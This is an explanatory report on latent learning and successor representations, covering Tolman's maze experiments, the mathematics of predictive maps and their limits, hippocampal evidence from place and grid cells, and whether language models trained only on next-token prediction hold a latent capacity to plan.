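# Predictive maps and latent planning: whether models trained only to predict can search over reachable outcomes

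## What does it mean for a predictor to have a hidden capacity to plan?

Latent learning is learning that does not show in behaviour until the learner has a reason to use it. The psychologist Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea in 1929 after experiments on rats in mazes, and Edward Tolman made it part of his larger theory that animals form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. The idea has since come up again for artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. Language models do most of their learning by predicting what comes next in a text. This training gives them no goal to reach, but it may still teach them a good deal about what leads to what, which a planner needs to know. A network could then have a capacity to plan that nobody sees until a prompt or a little more training brings it out.

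### Rats without food

In the classic experiments, a rat had to get through a chain of T-shaped junctions, each with a blind alley on one side, to reach a box at the end. Rats that found food in the box from the first day entered fewer and fewer blind alleys. Other rats explored the same maze with the box empty and improved little. Three to eleven days later, the experimenters put food in the box. The rats that had already explored the maze then did markedly better than rats that were new to it and got food from their first run (recounted in Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*).

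In Tolman's best-known version, from 1930, he and Charles Honzik fed one group of rats in the maze every day, another group never, and a third from the eleventh day on. Soon after their first meal, the rats in the third group made as few errors as those fed every day. A rat could hardly learn fourteen junctions from one meal, so these rats must have learned most of the layout in the first ten days, when their behaviour gave little sign of it. Tolman concluded that reward affects what an animal does with its knowledge rather than whether it learns.

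What the rats learned while exploring also depended on how they moved. Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored until they reached the spot where food would later be placed, while others explored for the same time and left the maze from wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, but the rats that had finished at the food spot learned fastest.

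Psychologists still disagree about what the latent learning experiments show. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to two claims that many of them made: that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement, and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. Being lifted out of a maze, for example, might itself be rewarding. Tolman's separate shortcut experiment has weaker support. He and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, blocked it, and offered a fan of new paths; 19 of 53 rats took the one that led most directly to the food's old location. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments of this kind and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. This does not undermine the latent learning result, since a rat can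 know which junction follows which without knowing directions and distances across open space. But calling what the rat learns a "map" should imply no more than the test in question supports.

### Choosing with and without a model

The theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn to collect reward, supplies exact terms for all this. Take a woman who walks home from the station every evening. Each street corner is a *state*. Each turn she can take is an action, and the *transition* is the move to whichever corner that turn leads to. Her *policy* is her habit of turning one way or another at each corner. *Reward* is a number for how good it is to arrive somewhere: say 1 for home and 0 for everywhere else. The *discount*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*,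 define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

With γ = 0.9, a route that brings her home on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the station. A detour that takes seven moves is worth about 0.53.

One evening she has a headache and wants a pharmacy, which changes the rewards but not the layout of the streets. She has never needed a pharmacy before, but she remembers from idle strolls that there is one on a side street.

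*Model-free* choice relies on a stored score for each turn at each corner, built up over past walks. It takes almost no effort, because she only has to look up the scores and take the best turn. But all her scores are about getting home, so she walks straight past the side street, and only new experience can correct the scores. *Model-based* choice relies on a one-step model, which is knowledge of which corner each turn leads to. She works through possible routes in her head, sees which one ends at the pharmacy, and takes it the same evening. This takes more computation, since with two turns to choose from at every corner, looking ten corners ahead means considering 1,024 routes.

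Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, trace this distinction back to the dispute over Tolman's rats. They also describe a human version by Gläscher and colleagues, in which people first learned which choices led where and only afterwards heard what each end point was worth. People chose sensibly from the start, which Dolan and Dayan attribute to model-based control. But they could also have done this without imagining any routes, if they had stored, for each state, how often every other state tends to follow (the successor representation). Good behaviour after a change of reward therefore does not by itself show which method was used. Carvalho and colleagues similarly distinguish a predictive model, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, from a predictive representation, which stores ready-made answers to some questions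 and is of little help with the rest.

### From the walker to the network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In *next-token prediction*, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts the weights so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Tokens can also represent other things, such as street corners. A network could learn from thousands of logs of walks through the woman's town, each a list of corners in order, and its only task would be to predict the next corner.

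Most current language models are *transformers*, networks that can use information from earlier tokens when processing each token. A transformer has a stack of *layers*, each of which takes the numbers the layer below produced and computes new ones. These numbers are the network's *internal activity*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from this activity, such as the distance from the current corner to the pharmacy. In a *causal intervention*, they change the activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

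Probes and interventions support different conclusions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the model's future outputs from its activity, but nobody would say that it plans. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses. An intervention can check for this by removing the supposed plan. If the output stays the same, the network was not relying on that plan.

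In this report, a *pure predictor* is a model trained only to predict data, with no training by reward. The definition does not restrict what the data contains. People write text with purposes in mind, and most of the walkers in the logs were heading somewhere. A network that predicts such data well will reproduce some goal-directed behaviour by imitation alone, so purposeful-looking output is weak evidence that the network works anything out for itself.

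Few of the language models that people use are pure predictors. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the usual training sequence. Pretraining on a huge general corpus gives the model most of its abilities, supervised finetuning continues the same kind of learning on a much smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to raise the expected reward of its own outputs. Only the last stage treats the model as a policy. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers finish training each of two versions of their model with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

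Training by reward teaches a model to produce outputs for the sake of a later result, so researchers who find planning in such a model cannot tell from that alone whether prediction or reward produced it. Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments, for example, use instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-3 family, with base models in an appendix.

Even the term "base model", which usually means a model before finetuning, does not mark a clear category. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stage called mid-training, in which developers train the model on an extra 100 to 500 billion tokens rich in mathematics, science and code. They do this to instil habits such as checking, backtracking and splitting a task into subgoals, which reinforcement learning will later strengthen. The guide reports a comparison in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved reasoning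 in Qwen models, which had this kind of mid-training, but failed on Llama models, which did not. A mid-trained model can still meet the definition of a pure predictor, but its developers have chosen what it predicts in order to encourage planning-like behaviour. The cleanest way to address this is to run the same test on one model at successive stages of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, makes this possible by releasing a copy of its model from every major stage.

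### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a predictor "has learned to plan" may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The *map claim* is that the network stores what can follow what. The *use claim* is that something outside the network, or added to it later, can use that map to reach goals. The *search claim* is that the network itself compares possible futures before it acts.

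Accurate prediction is not enough to show that a network has a map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, point out that a lookup table could perfectly predict the next board in tic-tac-toe, and that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They ask for a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads the state of the world from the network's activity. They also ask that no equally simple function be able to read that state straight from the input, since the map would then already be in the data. Interventions can then show whether the predictions depend on the map. Li and colleagues deliberately do not require the network to simulate the results of actions.

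*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what such a map might look like. Transformers memorised the individual links in a network of points, and the vectors they learned for the points reflected how many links apart two points were, even when the two had never appeared together in training.

Logs of walks record where people go, which is only part of where they can go. A lane that nobody takes doesn't appear in them. A map of people's habits and a map of the streets will give much the same predictions on an ordinary evening, so a good test has to include moves that are possible but rare. Karn and Munn's work with rats shows that the distinction between possible and habitual moves matters.

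The use claim is about the network combined with an addition, which can be a prompt, a separate program that tries out routes, or a short round of further training. To support the claim, the combination must succeed on goals that were not in the training of either the network or the addition. It must also be compared with the same addition attached to an untrained network, because an addition that does just as well there has learned the streets by itself. For instance, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their transformers on complete paths to some end points and tested them on others, so the transformers' success should be attributed to the map and the path training together.

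A model can also fail to use what it knows. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on codebooks, lists that pair each input symbol with an output symbol. The models could recite a codebook from memory, and they could encode a message when the codebook was in front of them. But they almost always failed to encode from memory when they had seen the relevant pairs only in definitions and never in encoded messages. By contrast, a rat that learned where food was before it was ever hungry goes to the food once it is hungry. Still, such a failure is evidence against only one way of drawing on the knowledge, because the model succeeded on most of these cases when Lampinen and colleagues put the relevant earlier material back into its input.

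The search claim is the most demanding. Before the network outputs its next corner, its activity would have to represent more than one route, including routes it does not take. Changing the network's internal representation of one route's outcome should change the choice in the direction that a comparison would predict. The choice should also adapt when a street closes and no stored answer covers the new situation. If a separate program tries out routes on the network's map, the use claim can be true while the search claim is false, because the program compares the routes instead of the network.

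The term *latent planning* is now common in research on language models. Hanna and Ameisen apply it when an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it, as when "accountant" makes a model write "an" rather than "a". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that suppressing the representation change the words in between. A model can meet both conditions while representing only one possible future, so latent planning does not require search, which compares several. Latent planning is planning that a model already does without writing it out, whereas a model with a latent *capacity* to plan may not use it until something prompts it to.

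By these standards, the latent learning experiments are evidence of more than a map, because the rats used their knowledge without help. But the experiments do not settle whether the rats searched. Tolman noticed that rats often paused at a junction and looked one way and then the other. Dolan and Dayan report that the rats that did this more were better learners, and that the pausing faded with practice. This pattern is consistent with search giving way to habit, but it is hard to tell by watching whether a rat is comparing two futures or is merely unsure.

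## How does a successor representation make planning cheap, and where does it fail?

A successor representation (SR) is a table that gives, for each state, the number of visits an agent can expect to make to every state, with later visits counting for less. A walker who wants to reach a pharmacy instead of her home can consult such a table, based on where her walks tend to take her, rather than imagine every route. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the SR to solve a slightly different problem, which was how an agent that has learned the value of some states should generalise to others. Dayan proposed treating two states as alike to the extent that their successors are alike. Two corners on opposite sides of a railway line may be ten metres apart, but if they lead to different parts of town, the walker can infer little about one from what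 she learns at the other.

### The table and how to learn it

Fix a policy, and let $T$ be the matrix whose entry $T(s,s')$ is the probability that the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step under that policy. Multiplying $T$ by itself gives $T^2$, which holds the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The SR matrix $M$ adds up these matrices and discounts each further step by γ:

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots = (I-\gamma T)^{-1}$$

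The identity matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it counts the agent's current visit. The last step is the matrix version of the formula $1 + x + x^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-x)$. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ for an agent starting in $s$. If γ is instead read as the chance that the walk continues after each step, $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits before the walk stops. As *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* explains, a state's row in $M$ shows where the agent is likely to go from that state, and its column shows which states are likely to lead to it.

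Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state. The value of every state under the policy is then

$$V = MR, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, so their matrix is $T(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$. In the maze below, that would divide the values of A and B by 0.9 and leave the choice between them unchanged.

To choose her next corner, the walker only has to compare the pharmacy's entry in the rows for the two corners she could go to, instead of working through routes in her head. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that a value can be computed by multiplying a row by the rewards once, which one layer of a simple neural network can do. But storing the rows takes a lot of memory, since a town with 1,000 corners needs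 a million entries.

The agent doesn't have to know $T$ to learn $M$. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, *temporal-difference learning* adjusts the row for $s$:

$$M(s,\cdot)\leftarrow M(s,\cdot)+\alpha\left[\mathbf{1}_s+\gamma M(s',\cdot)-M(s,\cdot)\right]$$

Here $M(s,\cdot)$ is the whole row for $s$, $\mathbf{1}_s$ is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for $s$, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the row moves. The bracket is a prediction error. It is the difference between the agent's current row and an estimate based on the latest step, which is one visit to $s$ plus a discounted copy of the row for $s'$.

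### One maze and three changes

Consider a maze in which the start leads to either A or B. A leads to C, and C leads to X. B leads to Y or Z, and under the agent's old habit it goes to Y one time in ten and to Z nine times in ten. The walk ends at X, Y or Z. With γ = 0.9, the rows that matter are these:

| From | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
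| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

X is two steps from A, so its entry is 0.9², or 0.81. Z is one step from B and the agent goes there nine times in ten, so its entry is 0.9 × 0.9, also 0.81.

The learning rule fills in this table from the end backwards. Suppose α is 1 and all rows start at zero. On the first walk through A, C and X, each row gains only the visit to its own state. On the second walk, the row for C gains its entry for X. The row for A does not copy that entry from C until the third walk. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed people learn by this one-step rule but have mostly not tested it against alternatives. One alternative keeps a fading trace of recently visited states and updates their rows together, so the first walk would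 already give the row for A an entry for X.

With a reward of 10 at X, A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and B is worth 0, so the agent chooses A. If the reward moves to Z and the agent knows it, the same table gives 0 for A and 8.1 for B, and the agent switches to B without relearning any part of $M$. That choice is right, although 8.1 is a little too low. An agent that wants Z would turn towards it every time, which would make B worth 9.

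Now suppose the rewards change to 5 at X and 10 at Y. The table gives 4.05 for A and 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 for B, so the agent chooses A, even though going to B and then turning towards Y would give a value of 9. The table does record that Y can be reached from B, but the size of that entry reflects a habit that made sense only under the old rewards. If the agent started at B, it would compare Y with Z and choose correctly, but from the original start it goes to A and never reaches that choice.

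A less biased habit doesn't always prevent this error. If the agent had learned its table by tossing a coin at B, the entry for Y would be 0.45 and B would be worth 4.5, slightly more than A's 4.05. But if the reward at X were 6 instead of 5, A would be worth 4.86 and the agent would again wrongly choose A.

The third change is to the layout. The reward is 10 at X and 1 at Z, and C now leads to a dead end. The agent learns this only at C, for example because someone places the agent there. The row for C changes, but the row for A keeps its old entry of 0.81 for X. The agent therefore values A at 8.1 when its true value is 0, and passes up the reward at Z.

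| Situation | A by the SR | B by the SR | A at best | B at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at X | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 10 at Z | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 at X, 10 at Y | 4.05 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 9 |
| 10 at X, 1 at Z, C a dead end | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.9 |

Russek and colleagues simulated the same three kinds of change in larger grid mazes. The agent learned of each change only locally, by starting at the new reward or next to the new barrier. An agent that learned its SR by the rule above took the shortest path to a new reward on its first try. But it walked up to a new barrier instead of taking the detour, and it also failed when a new reward required a new habit along the way. Russek and colleagues tried many parameter settings and found none that made a failing method succeed, which means that the failures come from the methods themselves rather than from slow learning.

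In every case the agent multiplies stored counts by rewards and compares the totals. It doesn't work out what would follow from A or B when it chooses, because the counts already reflect what followed in past experience, under whatever policy the agent had then. The SR is therefore a cache of answers for one policy, and using it isn't search, even when it leads to the choice that search would have made.

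An exact SR holds more information than this agent uses. Since $M^{-1} = I-\gamma T$, a system that inverted the table would recover $T$, find that Y is one step from B, and could then search. So a stored SR could be part of a latent capacity to plan, but something else would have to do the searching. Inversion also wouldn't reveal the step from B to Y if the old habit had never led to Y, because Y would be missing from B's row in both $M$ and $T$.

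### Updating the table before the choice

One repair is to keep $T$ as well and recompute $M$ before each decision. Once the agent learns that C is a dead end, the new $M$ has a zero for X in the row for A, which solves the detour problem. But $T$ still contains the old habit at B, so with 5 at X and 10 at Y the agent would choose A as before. Simulations by Russek and colleagues confirm that this repair solves the detour problem but not the one caused by the old habit.

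Another repair is replay, in which the agent stores the steps it has taken and applies the learning rule to them again between decisions. With α = 1, replaying the step from A to C once copies C's new row into A's and lowers A's value to 0. The hippocampus seems to do something similar during rest, which is part of why this repair is appealing as a theory of the brain.

Russek and colleagues changed what the agent assumes during replay so that it could also correct outdated habits. Their method, SR-Dyna, keeps a row for each pair of a state and an action. When it replays a step, it assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one under the current rewards, whatever the agent did at the time. In the small maze, a replayed step into B would then continue to Y, and the agent would come to value going to B correctly. In their simulation, the agent learned of a larger reward, replayed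 10,000 randomly drawn steps, and then took the shortest path to that reward on the first try. With too little replay, SR-Dyna is no better than the plain SR and handles only changes of reward.

This makes flexible behaviour harder to interpret. Replay compares possible actions, but it can do so well before the decision, so an agent that takes the right detour after a rest may only be looking up a table it has already updated. Russek and colleagues suggest using timing to tell the methods apart. Preventing replay, with shorter rests or a distracting task, should hurt an agent that relies on it, while hurrying the choice should hurt an agent that searches when it chooses.

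### Keeping several policies

Instead of correcting one habit, an agent can store several and pick among them. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this, and also how to avoid keeping a column for every state. They describe each step by a short list of features φ, such as whether it leads to food or to medicine. A list of weights $w$ gives how much each feature is worth at present, so that the reward for the step is $\phi^{\top}w$, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The *successor features* $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of these features if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy π from then on. The value of the action is

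$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

A new goal only changes $w$. The SR is the special case with one feature for each state. If the agent has stored successor features for policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, it evaluates every available action under each policy with the new weights and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well in every state as the best of the stored policies. It can do better than all of them, because the agent chooses again in each state and can switch policies partway. If the stored values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20ε at γ = 0.9.

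Suppose the agent in the maze has a second stored policy, which turns towards Y at B. With 5 at X and 10 at Y, B is worth 0.9 under the old policy and 9 under the second, so the agent goes to B and then to Y. If neither policy turned towards Y at B, the theorem would still hold and the agent would still choose A. A second theorem quantifies this kind of loss, showing that the gap between the agent's policy and the best possible one depends on how far the new weights are from the nearest weights for which the agent has already stored an optimal policy. The method can't handle a rerouted C, because the change would make every stored policy's predictions out of date.

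Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space with four rooms, where an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on the way to a goal. They changed which kinds of object were good across 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. In a second experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others it had not trained on. However, the features they gave the arm were its distances to all twelve targets, so it already had information about the eight untrained ones. The four-room result doesn't depend on such help, since agents that learned their features from the first 20 tasks did about as well as an agent that had the correct features from the start.

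Choosing among stored policies is closer to search than using a single SR, because the agent compares several futures before it acts, although it worked them out earlier.

Later methods replace the list of policies with one network that covers a whole family. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, studied *forward-backward representations*, in which two networks produce lists of numbers whose product predicts the future visits of a policy suited to any given task. When the training data is small or one-sided, these networks overestimate the value of actions that the data doesn't contain. In one demonstration, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data for a simple maze. The standard method failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowers the value of unseen actions reached both. A table of counts has the opposite weakness, because it gives no weight to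 states the agent never visits.

### A table that does not depend on the goal

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, trace the trouble with habits to a single operation. The best choice now depends on the best choice at the next state, which depends on the best choice after that. Exact planning therefore has to take a maximum at every step, and no fixed table of averages can do this. They borrow a method from control engineering that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. The agent has a *default policy*, such as choosing at random, and pays a cost for departing from it. The cost grows with the difference between the policy it follows and the default, and a number $c$ sets how heavily it weighs against reward. The best values then have a direct solution:

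$$\exp(V^{*}/c)=D\,P\,\exp(R/c),\qquad D=\left(\mathrm{diag}\left(\exp(-R_N/c)\right)-T_N\right)^{-1}$$

$D$ is the *default representation*. $T_N$ holds the default policy's transitions among states where the walk continues, and $R_N$ holds the rewards in those states, usually a small penalty for each step. $P$ holds the probability of stepping from each of those states to each end state, and $R$ now holds only the rewards at the end states. The exponential applies to each number separately, and diag places the results on the diagonal of a matrix. Since $D$ doesn't depend on $R$, the agent can compute $D$ once and reuse it for any rewards at the end states.

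If every step costs the same amount $k$, then $D$ is just an SR for the default policy, with $e^{-k/c}$ as its discount, multiplied by a constant. So the map itself is hardly new. What matters is how the agent reads values from it, and the maze shows how much difference this makes. Put 5 at X and 10 at Y again, and keep the old habit as the default, with only one turn in ten towards Y. Let each step cost 1 and set $c$ to 1. A is then worth 5 − 2 = 3. For B, the formula gives

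$$V^{*}(B)=-1+\ln\left(0.1\,e^{10}+0.9\,e^{0}\right)\approx 6.7$$

The agent correctly goes to B, even though it uses the same habit that caused the SR's error. An ordinary average counts only a tenth of Y's reward. Here the agent averages exponentials, and since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, Y dominates the average even at one chance in ten. Taking the logarithm then gives a value close to the maximum, which is 9 after subtracting the step penalty.

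The method works only with a suitable $c$. At $c$ = 10, B is worth about 0.6 and the agent goes to A. A very small $c$ makes the approximation nearly exact, but the agent has to multiply tiny probabilities by very large exponentials, which Piray and Daw consider hard for neurons with limited precision. The default policy must also take every useful move at least occasionally. If it never turned towards Y, Y's term would be zero for any $c$.

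Piray and Daw compared the method with exact planning on random decision trees seven levels deep, and its choices were close to optimal. In a maze of 100 squares, it found the shortest path between every pair of squares. Changing the layout still makes $D$ wrong, but they show how to correct it without recomputing it from scratch. When the exits from one state change, adding one simple matrix updates every affected row. The same algebra would correct an SR after C becomes a dead end, though the SR would still reflect the old policy.

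The derivation's main restriction is its assumption that the agent can always choose its next state. Piray and Daw give an example in which each of the two actions in a state leads by chance to either +10 or −10. Their approximation treats the good outcome as if the agent could choose it, so it overvalues the state and sends the agent there. The method also handles only one end goal at a time, so a tour of several goals must be split into separate trips.

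### Why the table brings out large-scale structure

An eigenvector of $T$ is a pattern of numbers over the states that keeps its shape when each state's number is replaced by the average over its possible next states. The pattern only grows or shrinks by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, so that $Tu=\lambda u$. Applying $T$ again multiplies the pattern by λ again, and the series for $M$ becomes an ordinary geometric series:

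$$Mu=\left(1+\gamma\lambda+\gamma^2\lambda^2+\cdots\right)u=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,u$$

So $u$ is also an eigenvector of $M$. If $T$ is symmetric, meaning a move from $s$ to $s'$ is as likely as the reverse, its eigenvectors are real and can be combined to form any pattern over the states. The SR then consists of the same patterns as $T$, with different weights.

For example, a walker on a ring road with eight corners might toss a coin at each corner to choose left or right. One eigenvector of $T$ rises and falls once around the ring and has λ ≈ 0.71. Another alternates between high and low at every corner and has λ = −1. In $T$, the alternating pattern has the larger weight in absolute value. In $M$, with γ = 0.9, the smooth pattern has a weight of 2.75 and the alternating one only 0.53. Summing over many steps blurs differences between neighbouring corners more than differences between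 opposite sides of the ring. A γ closer to 1 strengthens this effect.

The result has limits. The small maze has only one-way moves, so its $T$ is not symmetric and all its eigenvalues are zero. Strong one-way habits cause similar problems in larger environments. *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) trains neural networks to produce the leading eigenvector of the default representation directly from coordinates or images, and avoids the problem by averaging the transition matrix with its transpose. More importantly, finding these smooth patterns inside a brain or a network would not show that it stores an SR, because a one-step matrix has the same eigenvectors. The evidence would have to come from the eigenvectors' relative weights.

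The same table is also used outside reinforcement learning. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, scores a page by how often a random surfer would land on it. In the personalised version, the surfer follows a link with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to a chosen starting page. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (Millidge, 2025) shows that the scores for a surfer who starts at page $s$ are the row of $M$ for $s$ multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns expected visits into probabilities. Millidge suggests that the hippocampus could therefore use one computation for both memory retrieval and navigation. But a search engine uses the table only to rank pages, so a system can hold it without planning.

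## What is the evidence that brains hold predictive maps?

Many neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, fire mainly when an animal is in one spot. Researchers call such a neuron a *place cell* and the spot its *place field*. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains *grid cells*, each of which fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. On the traditional view, place cells mark where the animal is, and together they make up Tolman's cognitive map. According to the predictive-map theory, place cell firing also reflects where the animal is likely to go next.

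### Place cells as columns of the table

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that each place cell stands for one state and fires at a rate proportional to the SR's entry for that state, given the animal's current location. The firing rates of all the cells at any moment then give one row of the table, and a single cell's firing rates across the whole room give one column.

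In an open room, the predictive-map theory is hard to tell apart from the traditional view. An animal that wanders at random soon revisits nearby spots and takes longer to reach distant ones, so a column of the SR looks like an ordinary round place field. The theory's predictions differ only where, because of habits or obstacles, the places the animal is likely to visit next are not simply the closest ones. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore compared it with two simpler accounts, in which firing depends either on the straight-line distance to the centre of the field or on the walking distance around obstacles.

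If a rat always runs rightwards along a track with ten stops and γ = 0.9, the cell for stop 6 should fire at full strength at stop 6, at 0.9 of that at stop 5 and at 0.81 at stop 4, because stop 6 still lies ahead. It should be silent at stop 7, since the rat will not pass stop 6 again on that run. The field therefore stretches backwards, against the direction of travel, whereas both distance accounts give a symmetrical field. Recordings from animals that ran repeatedly in one direction show this backward skew, which is the clearest case of the SR explaining something that distance does not.

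The effect of barriers on place fields is weaker evidence for predictive maps, because a field based on walking distance would also stop at a wall. An SR field stops there because a rat on one side rarely reaches the other side soon afterward. Stachenfeld and colleagues also simulated an experiment by Alvernhe and colleagues in which a barrier forced rats to take a detour, and place fields near the barrier changed more than distant ones. The SR shows the same pattern because it gives less weight to locations the rat would reach later, so a blocked path hardly changes the predictions made from far away.

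The theory only partly explains how rewards affect place fields. In an experiment by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool until they found a hidden platform to rest on. The segment with the platform contained the most place field centres, followed by the segment just before it. In Stachenfeld and colleagues' simulation, the animal lingers near the platform and swims in one direction, which raises firing there and skews the fields backwards into the preceding segment. But they acknowledge that the simulated fields also grow larger near the platform, while the real ones did not. Their account also implies that a new reward should change place fields only gradually, as the animal's habits change, because the SR does not include rewards.

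These were simulations of results that other groups had already published. Stachenfeld and colleagues gave the simulated animals suitable movement habits instead of letting them learn any. The matches show that an SR could produce such fields from those habits, which is a weaker result than a prediction that an experiment later confirms.

### Grid cells as smooth patterns

Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that grid cells encode the smooth eigenvectors of the SR with the largest eigenvalues. Reconstructing the SR from these eigenvectors would filter out noise and fill gaps in what the brain had learned so far, while still keeping places on opposite sides of a wall distinct.

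The main evidence is that grids depend on the shape of the room. Krupic and colleagues found that grids line up with the walls of a square room but vary in orientation in a round one, and that the grids in the two halves of a trapezoidal room differ. The eigenvectors show the same patterns, and they also reproduce the broken, repeating fields that grid cells show in a maze of parallel corridors.

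A purely spatial account can explain much of this too. Dordek and colleagues computed the main patterns in the joint activity of simulated place cells with plain round fields, and got grid-like results without any prediction. The grids became more hexagonal and evenly spaced when they also required the patterns to have no negative values, since firing rates cannot be negative. The SR's eigenvectors also need some addition of this kind, because in a rectangular room their spacing can differ between the long and short directions, while real grids have about the same spacing in every direction. Even a perfect match to real grids would not distinguish the SR from a one-step transition matrix, because the two have the same eigenvectors.

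### When a door locks

Alvernhe's barrier changed what the rats could reach, but it also changed the shape of the space and how they moved through it, either of which could have altered the place cells. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, designed an experiment that changed only the connections between places. Five rats foraged for hours in four identical boxes arranged in a square and connected by swing doors. Between sessions, the experimenters locked either one door in both directions or all four doors in one direction. They used a small catch on top of each door, so a locked door looked and felt the same as an unlocked one until a rat pushed it. During a session, they used a bell to call the rat to a box where it would find food. Most of the analysis used only the periods when the rats were foraging inside a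 box, so that changes of route would not affect the results.

Within the first quarter of a session, the rats were pushing the locked doors less than the open ones. Duvelle and colleagues recorded the rats' place cells in CA1, part of the hippocampus, and found no matching change. Of 261 cells in the sessions with one locked door, 13 changed in a way that could reflect the lock, but at least as many had changed between two sessions in which every door was open. Another 161 cells from the one-way sessions showed the same result. Even place fields within 25 centimetres of a locked door kept their size, position and firing rate.

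This is direct evidence against the theory in its original form, which predicts that fields near a blocked passage will change. In the theory's defence, Duvelle and colleagues point out that the SR depends on the animal's policy, and a rat hunting for scattered food has no steady route, so the predicted effects might appear only when behaviour is repetitive. If that is right, place cells reflect an animal's routines and are a poor guide to what it can reach. The brain might also store the connections elsewhere, in another region or in which place cells fire together, but then the firing rates of place cells in CA1 are not the table.

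### A longer horizon in the subiculum

CA1 sends much of its output to the subiculum, where some cells fire along walls and others in corners. Under the boundary vector cell model, the usual explanation for the wall cells, each cell responds to a wall at a particular distance and direction. Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, suggest that these cells hold successor features, with place cells supplying the basic features. They simulated place fields and ran the learning rule along paths that real rats and mice had taken. Because rodents keep close to walls and pause in corners, a place field beside a wall turned into a long strip, and a field in one corner spread to the neighbouring corners.

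The resulting mix of cells was realistic. By a standard test, 41% of 1,285 recorded subicular cells counted as boundary cells, against 36% of the simulated successor features. (For plain place fields, Bennett and colleagues report both 287 in 1,200 and 13.9%. These figures disagree, but both are well below the real share.) In a square box, 7% of the real cells, 5% of the successor features and none of the plain place fields counted as corner cells. The recorded boundary cells also responded mostly to nearby walls, as the successor features did. The boundary vector model fits less well because it usually spreads its cells evenly over distances and directions. But that even spread is a modelling choice, and a version with more cells tuned to nearby walls would close part of the gap.

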